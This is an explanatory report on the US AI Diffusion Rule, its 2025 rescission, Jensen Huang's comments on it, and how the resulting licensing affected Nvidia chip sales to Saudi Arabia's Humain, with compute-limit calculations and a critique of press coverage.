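# Jensen Huang at the Riyadh forum and Trump's rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule

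## The AI Diffusion Rule and what it meant for Saudi Arabia

On 13 May 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, announced at the Saudi-U.S. Investment Forum in Riyadh a sale to Humain, an AI company that the Saudi crown prince had launched the day before. Goldman (2025) reported in *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* that the first delivery would be 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. On the same day, the US Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many such chips Saudi Arabia could import. The significance of this timing depends on how the rule would have affected Saudi Arabia and which other controls applied.

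### Export licences and the controls before 2025

An export licence is government permission, granted case by case, to ship a controlled item to a given buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences for AI chips. BIS also publishes how it will treat whole classes of application. It generally approves applications under a "presumption of approval" unless something about the deal raises concern, and normally rejects those under a "presumption of denial". A "licence exception" lets an exporter ship without applying if it meets certain conditions. BIS's authority also covers chips made abroad using American technology or tools, including Nvidia's, most of which are made in Taiwan.

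Washington controls chip exports because chips are the part of AI that a government can most easily count and stop. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, while the basic designs and code are often public or open to copying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed these controls on China in October 2022. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS repeated its concern that China could use the chips to modernise its military, improve calculations for designing weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and run mass surveillance.

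Saudi Arabia came under the chip controls a year after China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into lettered groups by the concerns they raise. In October 2023 it extended the licence requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in the friendlier groups A:5 or A:6, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Saudi Arabia has been in D:4, the missile-technology group, since at least 2011, when BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) listed it there and in D:3 (chemical and biological weapons). It is in neither A:5 nor A:6, so exporters needed a licence to send it advanced data-centre chips fifteen months before the AI Diffusion Rule existed.

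From October 2024, BIS also let data centres in such countries apply for "validated end user" status, which allowed them to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they accepted security conditions. A country's group can also change. In July 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026), the United Arab Emirates moved from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, and its government and approved companies gained licence-free access to advanced chips.

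### How the rule worked

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden presidency, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration announced the rule's rescission two days before that deadline, but the text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

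By default, the rule required a licence or an exception to export an advanced AI chip to any buyer in any country. BIS eased this requirement by different amounts for different countries, which produced three tiers.

The top tier was the United States and 18 allies and partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy as many chips as they liked after certifying that they would follow the rules. The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran, for which BIS kept its existing presumption of denial. Every other country, including Saudi Arabia, was in the middle tier. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank, pointed out that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland shared this tier with Yemen.

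BIS expressed the middle tier's limits in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI work when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did some weaker chips with high performance relative to their area. The TPP of a shipment or a whole country is the sum of the TPPs of all its chips.

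| Limit for the middle tier | TPP | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per calendar year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Country allocation, total for 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| Country allocation with a government agreement | up to 1,580 million | about 100,000 |
| Approved data-centre operator, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | about 100,000 |
| Approved data-centre operator, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | about 270,000 |
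| Approved data-centre operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 |

The country allocation was a single total for three years. Exporters still needed a licence for each sale, but BIS would presume approval until the country had used up its 790 million TPP and refuse applications after that. A government could double the allocation by giving Washington assurances about how it would protect the chips.

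A company from any country outside the bottom tier could apply to become a "national validated end user". If it passed a security review by several US agencies, it received a separate allowance in each country where it built, and that allowance grew eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the allowances to keep each operator's cluster about a year, or one generation of models, behind what it expected the most advanced training runs to need. American and allied firms could seek a "universal" status, which let them place up to 7 per cent of their total AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says that chips for operators with either status did not count against the host country's allocation. The 50,000 figure therefore bound only buyers without approved status,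 although the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a cap on each country. Several approved companies could have built in Saudi Arabia at once, each with its own allowance.

It is less clear whether Saudi buyers could have used the small-order exception. In its explanation of the rule, BIS said the exception was open to every country outside the bottom tier. But a clause in the rule allowed only a short list of licence exceptions for shipments to D:4 countries, and the small-order exception is not on that list. The omission may have been a drafting error, but read literally, the rule would have required a Saudi university to apply for a licence to buy a few dozen chips.

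The rule also contained the first US export controls on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. The controls applied to closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS exempted open-weight models, and also any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal it. It was strict about the rest because stolen weights can be copied indefinitely. An American company could have stored such a model in its own Saudi data centre if it met the security conditions, but a Saudi company asking for the weights would have faced a presumption of denial.

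### The reasons for the rule and the case against it

The Biden administration wanted above all to stop diversion, the movement of chips from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. BIS pointed to public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. CSIS explained that even if inspectors cannot watch every warehouse, national limits can at least reduce the surplus of chips that might leak to China.

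The rule's other aim, as the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), was to keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. American companies with universal status had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in top-tier countries, including the United States.

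The second aim mattered more for Saudi Arabia. The rule closed a gap in countries that had been free of licensing, but Saudi Arabia was already subject to it. The kingdom had energy and capital, and data-centre companies go where power is cheap and governments offer financial support. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, told Goldman that some partnership with the Gulf states made sense, but she worried about giving unrestricted access to authoritarian governments that might one day no longer need the United States.

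The main objection was that Washington was ranking friendly states as second-class. The rule put Poland and the Baltic countries, all NATO members, in the middle tier, along with Switzerland. The Trump administration argued that the rule would have damaged US diplomatic relations and American innovation, according to the law firm Steptoe. Nvidia also opposed it. Defenders of the rule argued that few middle-tier countries were serious contenders in AI. CSIS replied that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". It expected these countries to drift away from American technology, perhaps towards open models from China.

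That forecast can't be checked because BIS never enforced the rule. The rule also had support within the industry. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic, an American AI developer that buys such chips rather than selling them, called the rule essential for competing with China and curbing chip smuggling, and asked the new administration to keep and strengthen it.

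### What changed for Saudi Arabia

The charge of demotion fits Poland or Switzerland better than it fits Saudi Arabia. Those countries had been able to buy advanced chips without a licence, and the rule would have taken that away. Saudi buyers already needed one. For them the rule offered a published quantity that Washington would normally approve, along with a defined path to much more, and CSIS counted parts of the Middle East among the possible winners for this reason. (It went slightly too far in describing purchases within the country allocation as licence-free. The exporter still had to apply, though with good odds.)

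The allocation was a hard cap, and newer chips would have reached it quickly. By CSIS's conversion, an allocation worth 50,000 H100s would cover only about 13,200 of the GB300, the more powerful Nvidia system promised to Humain. The first delivery of 18,000 chips would have exceeded Saudi Arabia's entire default allocation through 2027 by more than a third. It would have fitted within the limit if Riyadh had secured the government agreement that doubled the allocation. It would also have fitted under approved status, which would have allowed a single operator about 21,000 GB300s in one country by the third quarter of 2025, on the same conversion. Humain planned for hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, well above the roughly 84,000 that one approved operator could have installed by 2027, though BIS had set no limits for later years.

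The rule would have allowed the Riyadh sale, but a sale of that size would have depended on a security review or a deal between governments. The announced rescission removed both that condition and the presumption of approval. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the older licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 remained, and Saudi Arabia was still in D:4. Egan told Goldman that the kingdom had lobbied since the start of Trump's second term to get off the list of restricted countries. Scrapping the rule did not take it off the list, and Nvidia still needed a licence to ship Humain's chips.

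## What Huang said in Riyadh and in the two weeks after

### Riyadh, 13 May

Huang's recorded remarks in Riyadh are about Humain and Saudi Arabia's plans for AI, not export rules. He told the forum's audience of officials and business leaders that he was "so delighted to be here to help celebrate the grand opening" of Humain. He also praised the "incredible vision" of a country building its own AI infrastructure, as Rogelberg reported in *Nvidia's huge deal with AI startup Humain* (2025). He added that Saudi Arabia's plentiful energy would help Nvidia do new things in AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to send 18,000 AI GPUs*. In a written statement Nvidia released with the deal, he said, "AI, like electricity and internet, is essential infrastructure for every nation."

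Reporters, not Huang, linked the sale to the cancelled rule, and they did not always describe the rule correctly. Tom's Hardware wrote that the rule would have blocked even a tenth of the order, which seems to mistake the small-order limit of about 1,700 H100s for the most a Saudi buyer could have bought.

Trump spoke at the forum that evening and praised Huang for the money Nvidia would spend in the United States, rather than for its chip sales abroad. "What a job you've done," he told Huang, thanking him for investing $500 billion in the country. He repeated Huang's boast of having 99 per cent of the chip market, adding "I don't know," and remarked that Tim Cook of Apple had not come. The official text, *Remarks at the Saudi-United States Investment Forum in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia* (2025), runs to a dozen pages and contains one major piece of policy news, the end of US sanctions on Syria,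 but never mentions the AI Diffusion Rule.

There is no record of Huang thanking Trump for the rescission in Riyadh. The press reported only a few sentences of what he said on stage, and he may have thanked Trump in the rest of his remarks or in private. His earliest datable praise is from Taipei, four days later. Huang later recalled that Trump had announced the reversal while he was in the Middle East. He had the week right, but the Commerce Department made the announcement.

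### Taipei, 17 to 21 May

From the Gulf, Huang went to Taiwan for Computex, a large annual computing trade fair. On Saturday 17 May he told Bloomberg News that "limiting American technology around the world is precisely wrong" and that Washington should maximise it instead. According to Droulers' report of the interview, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025), Huang welcomed Trump's new measures and denied that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. He later acknowledged smuggling when he testified to Congress, according to Arab News' *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026).

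Huang had already taken this position in Washington on 30 April, two weeks before the rescission was announced. He said then that he wanted the administration to change its rules on exporting AI technology and "accelerate the diffusion" of it, as Fortune (2025) reported. He therefore did not invent the position in Taipei to please the president.

On Monday 19 May, after his keynote speech at Computex, Huang gave an interview to Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. In *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), he said the rule was "exactly wrong for America" and would "exactly cause us to lose our lead". Thompson, who openly agreed with him, suggested that with the rule gone Huang was halfway to what he wanted. Huang disagreed, saying that access to the Chinese market was about 90 per cent of the matter. When Thompson replied that this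 left 10 per cent done, Huang answered "Exactly." He later praised the rescission in superlatives, although he had rated it at about a tenth of what was needed.

Huang's most quoted remarks come from a question-and-answer session with reporters a day or two later, where he called the rescission "a great reversal of a wrong policy". Reuters dated the session to Wednesday 21 May and the BBC to Tuesday 20 May. Tuesday looks likelier, because a reporter there referred to a product announcement from around Monday's keynote as something Huang "did yesterday".

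### Which policy he called a failure

At the same session Huang said that "the export control was a failure". This was not a verdict on the AI Diffusion Rule, although several outlets reported it as one. Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025), a lightly edited transcript of most of the session, shows what each answer was about.

| Who asked | The question | Huang's words | The policy he meant |
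|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified reporter | Nvidia's strategy for NVLink Fusion, its technology for linking chips | "the export control was a failure" | Controls on sales to China |
| Reuters | How Nvidia would sustain its growth | "a great reversal of a wrong policy" | AI Diffusion Rule |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Whether the reversal would continue | "proven to be fundamentally flawed" | AI Diffusion Rule |

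Huang came to the "failure" remark indirectly, while answering a question about linking chips. He moved on to other companies' chips, then to export controls and the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia could no longer sell in China. After a short exchange in Mandarin, he said he was not upset at the policy but thought it was wrong, because Nvidia had nearly 95 per cent of the Chinese market at the start of the Biden administration and now had 50 per cent. He did not mention the AI Diffusion Rule in that answer, and his figures could show little about its effects because BIS never enforced it.

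Reuters conflated Huang's comments on the China export controls with his comments on the AI Diffusion Rule. Its report, which ran as BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025), correctly applied "a failure" to the China controls in its opening, but the next paragraph described the comments as aimed at the AI Diffusion Rule. The report then joined the "failure" sentence to the one about flawed assumptions, as though Huang had said them consecutively. In the transcript, at least five other questions come between them. Jackson's *NVIDIA CEO Huang Backs AI Diffusion Rule Repeal, Calls It 'A Failure'* (2025) also misapplied the quote to the rule in its headline.

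The BBC's *Nvidia boss calls US chip policy a 'failure'* (2025) correctly applied the word "failure" to the controls on chip exports to China, but made a different error by describing the administration as dropping rules that blocked those exports. The rescission left the China controls in force, and Trump had tightened them a month earlier by restricting the H20. A reader of these reports could easily conclude, wrongly, that Trump had just ended the policy Huang called a failure.

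Some of the blame is Huang's. He moved between the two policies freely, and he had told Thompson that they "go hand in hand".

Huang praised the rule's removal without knowing what would replace it. When asked what would happen next, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he did not know the details: "The policy hasn't come out." The news reports left this out. According to Reuters, officials were considering a worldwide licensing system based on agreements between governments, which could have turned out looser or stricter than the three tiers.

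### The earnings call and the Bloomberg interview

Huang spoke to analysts and investors on Nvidia's quarterly earnings call on 28 May. Speaking first about China, he said US policy rested on the assumption that China could not make AI chips, which he called "always questionable" and now "clearly wrong". Later he said, "It was really terrific to see that the AI Diffusion Rule was rescinded." He added that "President Trump wants America to win" and that Trump understood other countries were in the race too.

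Sternlicht, in *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion* (2025), noticed how he handled the president's name. Trump received credit by name for scrapping the rule, while "the U.S." took the blame for the restrictions on China, though the newest of those were Trump's own. Sternlicht also saw that Huang was crediting Trump with wanting to spread American technology just after criticising the government for keeping it out of China. (The article does misdate the rescission to January.)

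He had done the same in Taipei, where he measured Nvidia's losses in China from the start of Biden's term and appealed to "the US government" to let the H20 back into China. Thompson pointed out to him that the administration now opening up the Gulf had also cut off the H20. Huang first said "I support the President, I believe in the President," then called the H20 ban "deeply painful."

Huang had an obvious reason to praise the Trump administration, because Nvidia needed licences from it to make sales. His compliments are therefore poor evidence of what he thought of Trump's chip policy as a whole. He is easier to believe on the AI Diffusion Rule, because he had been making the same case against it before Trump rescinded it.

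Huang's warmest words came in a Bloomberg television interview after the results. Asked whether he trusted Trump and the direction of policy, Huang named two ideas he found "incredible". He called the first, tariffs, "utterly visionary" and finished with "These two initiatives are completely visionary", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says Trump's tariff plan is 'utterly visionary'*. The article identifies the second initiative as the rescission but quotes his explanation only for the tariffs. The Computex session and the earnings call are better sources for his view of the rescission in his own words.

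### The argument for spreading American technology

Huang gave reasons as well as compliments. He set them out most fully to Thompson and repeated parts of them at the Computex session and on the earnings call. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Countries will build AI whether or not the United States helps them. Every region, Huang says, now wants AI infrastructure of its own.
2. They will build it on whatever chips they can get. If Nvidia can't sell to them, "somebody else is more than happy to provide it". Weaker chips are no great obstacle, because a data centre can use more of them if it has the power.
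3. Chips are a platform. The more of one kind are in use, the more developers write software for them, which makes them more useful and sells more of them.
4. A sale lost to a rival therefore costs more than its price, because it helps the rival's platform grow. The rival he has in mind is Huawei, the Chinese technology company. A platform that grows up in China while Nvidia is shut out will later spread abroad.
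5. So limits on American sales weaken the lead they were supposed to protect, and Washington should sell as widely and as quickly as it can.

CSIS had made a milder version of this forecast about the middle tier. Huang went further and told reporters that the rule's mistake was its "fundamental assumption" that only the United States could provide AI. BIS didn't justify the rule that way, and neither of its stated aims requires America to be the only supplier. Still, Huang has a point, since a cap on purchases does little if the buyer can get comparable chips elsewhere.

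Huang and the rule's defenders also meant different things by leading in AI. Huang saw a Saudi data centre full of Nvidia chips as an American success, while the Biden officials who wanted frontier training kept at home or with close allies saw its location as part of the problem. Sales figures can't settle that disagreement, but most of the numbered steps are claims of fact that evidence could support or undermine.

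The claim that buyers will go elsewhere depends on whether Huawei can supply large numbers of AI chips outside China after meeting demand at home. The obvious test is Huawei's shipments to middle-tier countries. Huang instead cited Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market, which is a different case. Washington had banned sales of Nvidia's best chips to China outright and, by Huang's account, local rivals had government support. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let middle-tier countries keep buying Nvidia's best chips, within limits.

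Saudi Arabia offers better evidence. Buyers there already needed licences for advanced chips, and Humain still turned to Nvidia and its American rival AMD. This suggests that licensing had not yet driven the Saudis to Huawei, but one company's choice is weak evidence, especially as the Trump administration was courting the kingdom at the time. Washington was also making Huawei a riskier choice. When the Commerce Department announced the rescission, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, as Rogelberg reported.

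Another weakness of the market-share figure is that it measures Nvidia's sales, while the controls on China were meant to limit what Chinese developers and the Chinese military could do. Huang argued that "nothing changed", because Chinese researchers were still doing AI research. But a policy intended to slow them down could be working even if their research continues. Judging its effect requires comparing the computing power they have with what they would have had if Nvidia had been free to sell them its best chips. Huang also told Thompson that the restrictions had spurred Chinese companies on, and that he had expected China to keep pace at every step regardless. If China would have kept pace anyway, the controls explain less of Nvidia's lost share.

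The platform step in Huang's argument depends on how hard it is for developers to switch chips. He is right that early sales matter a great deal if developers who move to Huawei's chips stay there once Nvidia's are available again, but not if they can easily move their models across. One of his own examples may weaken his argument. He told reporters that DeepSeek's model was built on Nvidia's chips and now "runs incredibly well everywhere". If "everywhere" includes other companies' chips, building on Nvidia did not tie the model to Nvidia.

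Huang's argument also assumes that Nvidia can make enough chips for everyone, which he hardly discussed. When Bloomberg asked on 17 May whether he would now have to put Middle Eastern customers first, he replied that "with proper forecasting" Nvidia could supply everyone. Waiting times for American buyers would show whether he was right. If chips were scarce, export limits would have changed who received them more than how many Nvidia sold, and some of the chips promised to Humain would otherwise have gone to US data centres.

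## What government documents and chip licences show

The Commerce Department announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule in a press release. It then took six months to approve chips for Humain and eighteen months to remove most of the rule from the regulations.

### Two versions of one press release

The Commerce Department published its announcement of 13 May 2025 as a web page and a PDF. It wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission in the PDF, dated 12 May, and "announced" one on the web page, dated 13 May. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares the two versions. The department later told GAO that it had only begun the process of writing a new regulation and had taken no final action, so "initiated" was the more accurate word.

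The web page may be a later revision. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), written on 13 May, used "initiated", and a note added afterwards says that BIS put out an updated release on 16 May. The web page is also milder about Huawei's Ascend chips than the warning in early news reports, because in it BIS only alerts industry to "the risks" of using them. The update would explain both differences, although GAO dates the web page to 13 May.

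BIS briefly explained its decision in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025, web version), objecting that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It gave no estimate of the cost and did not name the countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS promised to formalise the rescission in a regulation and to issue a replacement rule.

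BIS issued three pieces of guidance the same day, which Akin Gump summarised:

- **Huawei.** US law forbids companies to deal in an item when they know that someone broke the export rules in making or shipping it. BIS said it would presume that this ban covered three Ascend chips, the 910B, 910C and 910D, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission. It exempted buyers who only wanted to test a chip.
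- **Diversion.** BIS listed warning signs of smuggling and urged exporters to check new customers and cloud providers, especially outside a group of mostly allied countries to which Saudi Arabia does not belong.
- **Training for Chinese companies.** Exporters might need a licence if they knew a buyer would use the chips to train AI for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and knew that the AI would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

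### A rule in force that nobody enforced

A year after the announcement, GAO found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, while the Commerce Department was "operating as though the rule has been rescinded".

GAO based its decision on the Congressional Review Act, which requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect and gives Congress a limited time to overturn it. The department argued that its press release wasn't a rule, just a notice of how it meant to use its discretion. GAO considered the release's two parts separately. It agreed that the planned rescission was unfinished and not yet open to review. But the order to stop enforcement was final, applied to every exporter and lifted real obligations, so GAO concluded that the department should have submitted it to Congress. The decision did not revive the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was still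 describing in November 2026 as never enforced.

Ignoring the rule also caused a practical problem, because BIS had used it to rewrite some older controls, moving the licence requirement for advanced chips from one part of the regulations to another. Once BIS stopped enforcing the new text, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS answered that companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries still needed licences, wherever they took delivery.

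The same question arose for Saudi Arabia, because BIS had folded the country's older licence requirement into the worldwide one. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised a sale to Humain, which it would have had no reason to do if the company could already buy without a licence. This supports Baker McKenzie's view that the requirement survived.

In the federal government's regulatory agenda for spring 2025, BIS said it would rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and write a more streamlined framework for deploying American AI abroad. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal regulation.

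### The rule of 19 November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, though its main aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting, in other countries, the chips they cannot buy. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule (91 FR 74970), which applies at once while BIS collects comments. BIS (2026) introduced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is a strange thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. Huang had resigned from Nvidia days earlier, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around him.

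The repeal removed nearly everything distinctive about the AI Diffusion Rule. The deletions included the worldwide licence requirement, the country allocations, the small-order exception, the allowances for approved data-centre operators and the controls on model weights, according to an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

Two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster. One is a licence exception for shipments involved in manufacturing chips. The other, which matters more for the Gulf, is the worldwide reach of BIS's authority over foreign-made advanced chips, so BIS still controls those shipped directly from Taiwan to Riyadh.

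BIS also now requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it considers unusually risky for diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials.

The remote-access control applies everywhere. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China. That is about 760 H100s, or 200 GB300s on the conversion explained below. BIS counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among them. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software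 that chooses what shoppers and social media users see.

This closed a gap that BIS had knowingly left open. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use, in a third country, chips that no one could lawfully ship to China. Data centres already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also made claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements of this kind, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

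The November rule deleted provisions that exporters had not been complying with, since BIS never enforced them. The requirements exporters did face became stricter. A Malaysian data-centre company could generally buy advanced chips without a licence in October 2026, but by December it could not. Gayed presents the rule as one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, which is true of its text but not of the requirements exporters faced.

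The method of control changed too. The new rule relies on exporters and data centres knowing who their customers are, rather than on national ceilings. This avoids ranking friendly countries by quota, but it works only if those companies check their customers carefully and report what they find.

### What Saudi buyers need now

The November rule restores the older licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, so exporters still need a licence to ship chips to Humain, although BIS does not name the country in its summary of the rule.

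The rules are in one respect stricter for Saudi Arabia than for the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk. The exemption for American companies covers those five countries but not the older groups, which include Saudi Arabia. An American cloud company can put advanced chips in its own data centre in Malaysia if it reports this to the government, but it needs a licence to do the same in Saudi Arabia.

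A licence for the chips doesn't cover every possible user, either. If Humain installed them for Saudi customers and later rented more than 200 GB300s' worth of computing power to a Chinese company, that change would require another licence. BIS wrote the control to cover changes in use after delivery, even when the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

Washington has loosened these terms for the United Arab Emirates. The country left D:4 in July 2026, which would normally have freed all its buyers from the licence requirement, but BIS kept the requirement for buyers it had not approved, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). In the Federal Register, BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's close military and commercial partnership with the United States and its commitment to effective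 export controls. A similar change for Saudi Arabia would help Humain only if BIS also approved the company.

### The Humain order against the old limits

Nvidia's release of May 2025 describes a first phase in which Humain would buy a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s. It also describes an ambition to build data centres over five years with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts, holding several hundred thousand Nvidia chips. Only the first phase had both a named product and a definite number. The words "up to" and "several hundred thousand" left Humain free to buy far less, and even the purchase of the 18,000 chips depended on a licence.

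How the first phase compares with the AI Diffusion Rule depends on the TPP of a GB300. CSIS's conversion implies roughly 60,000 TPP each, and Nvidia's specifications lead to the same figure. The chip performs about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, and 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. The first phase therefore comes to:

18,000 × 60,000 = 1,080 million TPP

The table compares that total, and the 35,000 GB300s that the Commerce Department later authorised, with the old limits.

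| Limit under the AI Diffusion Rule | Million TPP | 18,000 GB300s | 35,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi allocation, total for 2025–2027 | 790 | 137% | 266% |
| Saudi allocation with a government agreement | 1,580 | 68% | 133% |
| One approved operator, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 68% | 133% |
| One approved operator, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 25% | 49% |

The calculation assumes that no other Saudi buyer had used any of the allocation and that "18,000 GB300s" means 18,000 processors. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that combines two of these processors with a central processing unit. If Humain had ordered 18,000 modules, the total would double to 2,160 million TPP, more than even the larger allocation allowed. Press reports consistently described the order as 18,000 chips, which supports the smaller total.

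The operator rows are also based on the assumption that Humain would have passed the security review. That was far from certain, because the company had existed for only one day when Huang announced the sale.

### The licence and the chips

In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to Humain and to G42, an AI company in the UAE, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The department said both companies could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. This most naturally means 35,000 each, nearly twice Humain's first phase. If the two had to split the total equally, Humain would get 17,500, which is 500 fewer than it originally ordered.

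After the rescission, Nvidia still needed this licence for the sale to go ahead, and the government granted it six months later.

The rescission affected the size of the sale. With the rule in force, even an approved operator would have had to wait until 2026 to install all 35,000 chips. Ending enforcement let the Trump administration approve that number without reaching a formal agreement with Riyadh or putting Humain through the rule's security review. The administration still imposed security terms, but it could set them for each deal.

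Humain soon planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about seventeen times the 35,000 its licence authorised. By September 2026 its data-centre plans could reach several gigawatts, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), which also reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Humain's next plan with Nvidia was much smaller. In October 2026 Humain said it would add up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). It planned to start installing Blackwell Ultra chips, the family that includes the GB300, in the last quarter of 2026, followed by Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027. It gave no contract value. About 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer that Humain did not identify, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia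 deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), so more than half of this expansion may serve a foreign company rather than Saudi Arabia's own AI industry.

The October figures also cast doubt on the original ambition. They work out at about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, counting everything the 84 megawatts has to power. At that rate, 500 megawatts would run about 160,000 chips, fewer than "several hundred thousand" suggests. The comparison is rough because the October plan includes newer chips that may draw more power. If the 27,000 chips are in addition to the first 18,000, the total of 45,000 exceeds the 2025 authorisation, and Humain would need further permission for some of them.

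There is no public count of the Nvidia chips that have reached Humain. The clearest evidence of working hardware is for chips from AMD, a competitor. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in August that systems built on AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers. Those chips also need a US licence, and they may count towards the same total as Nvidia's, because the Commerce Department stated its 2025 approval as the "equivalent" of a number of Nvidia GB300s.

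Humain's borrowing also hints at the pace. In November 2026 it signed loans worth up to $667 million with the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The larger loan is for substations and power lines that could support a gigawatt of computing. The smaller, up to $293 million, is for chips that will use about 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At the October plan's ratio, the smaller loan would pay for about 8,000 chips, less than half the number Huang had announced in Riyadh eighteen months earlier. Humain may have paid for other chips by different means, so the loan does not show how many it owns.

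## Nvidia's lobbying and the dispute over smuggled chips

### The campaign before Riyadh

Nvidia began campaigning against the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, the day the Biden administration announced it. In a statement that day, Ned Finkle, the company's head of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and compared it unfavourably with the first Trump administration's approach to AI. Biden had a week left in office, so the comparison was presumably meant for Trump.

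On 14 April Nvidia said it and its manufacturing partners would produce up to $500 billion of AI systems in the United States within four years. This seems to be the $500 billion that Trump thanked Huang for in Riyadh, although it was the value of the goods to be made, not a sum Nvidia had promised to invest.

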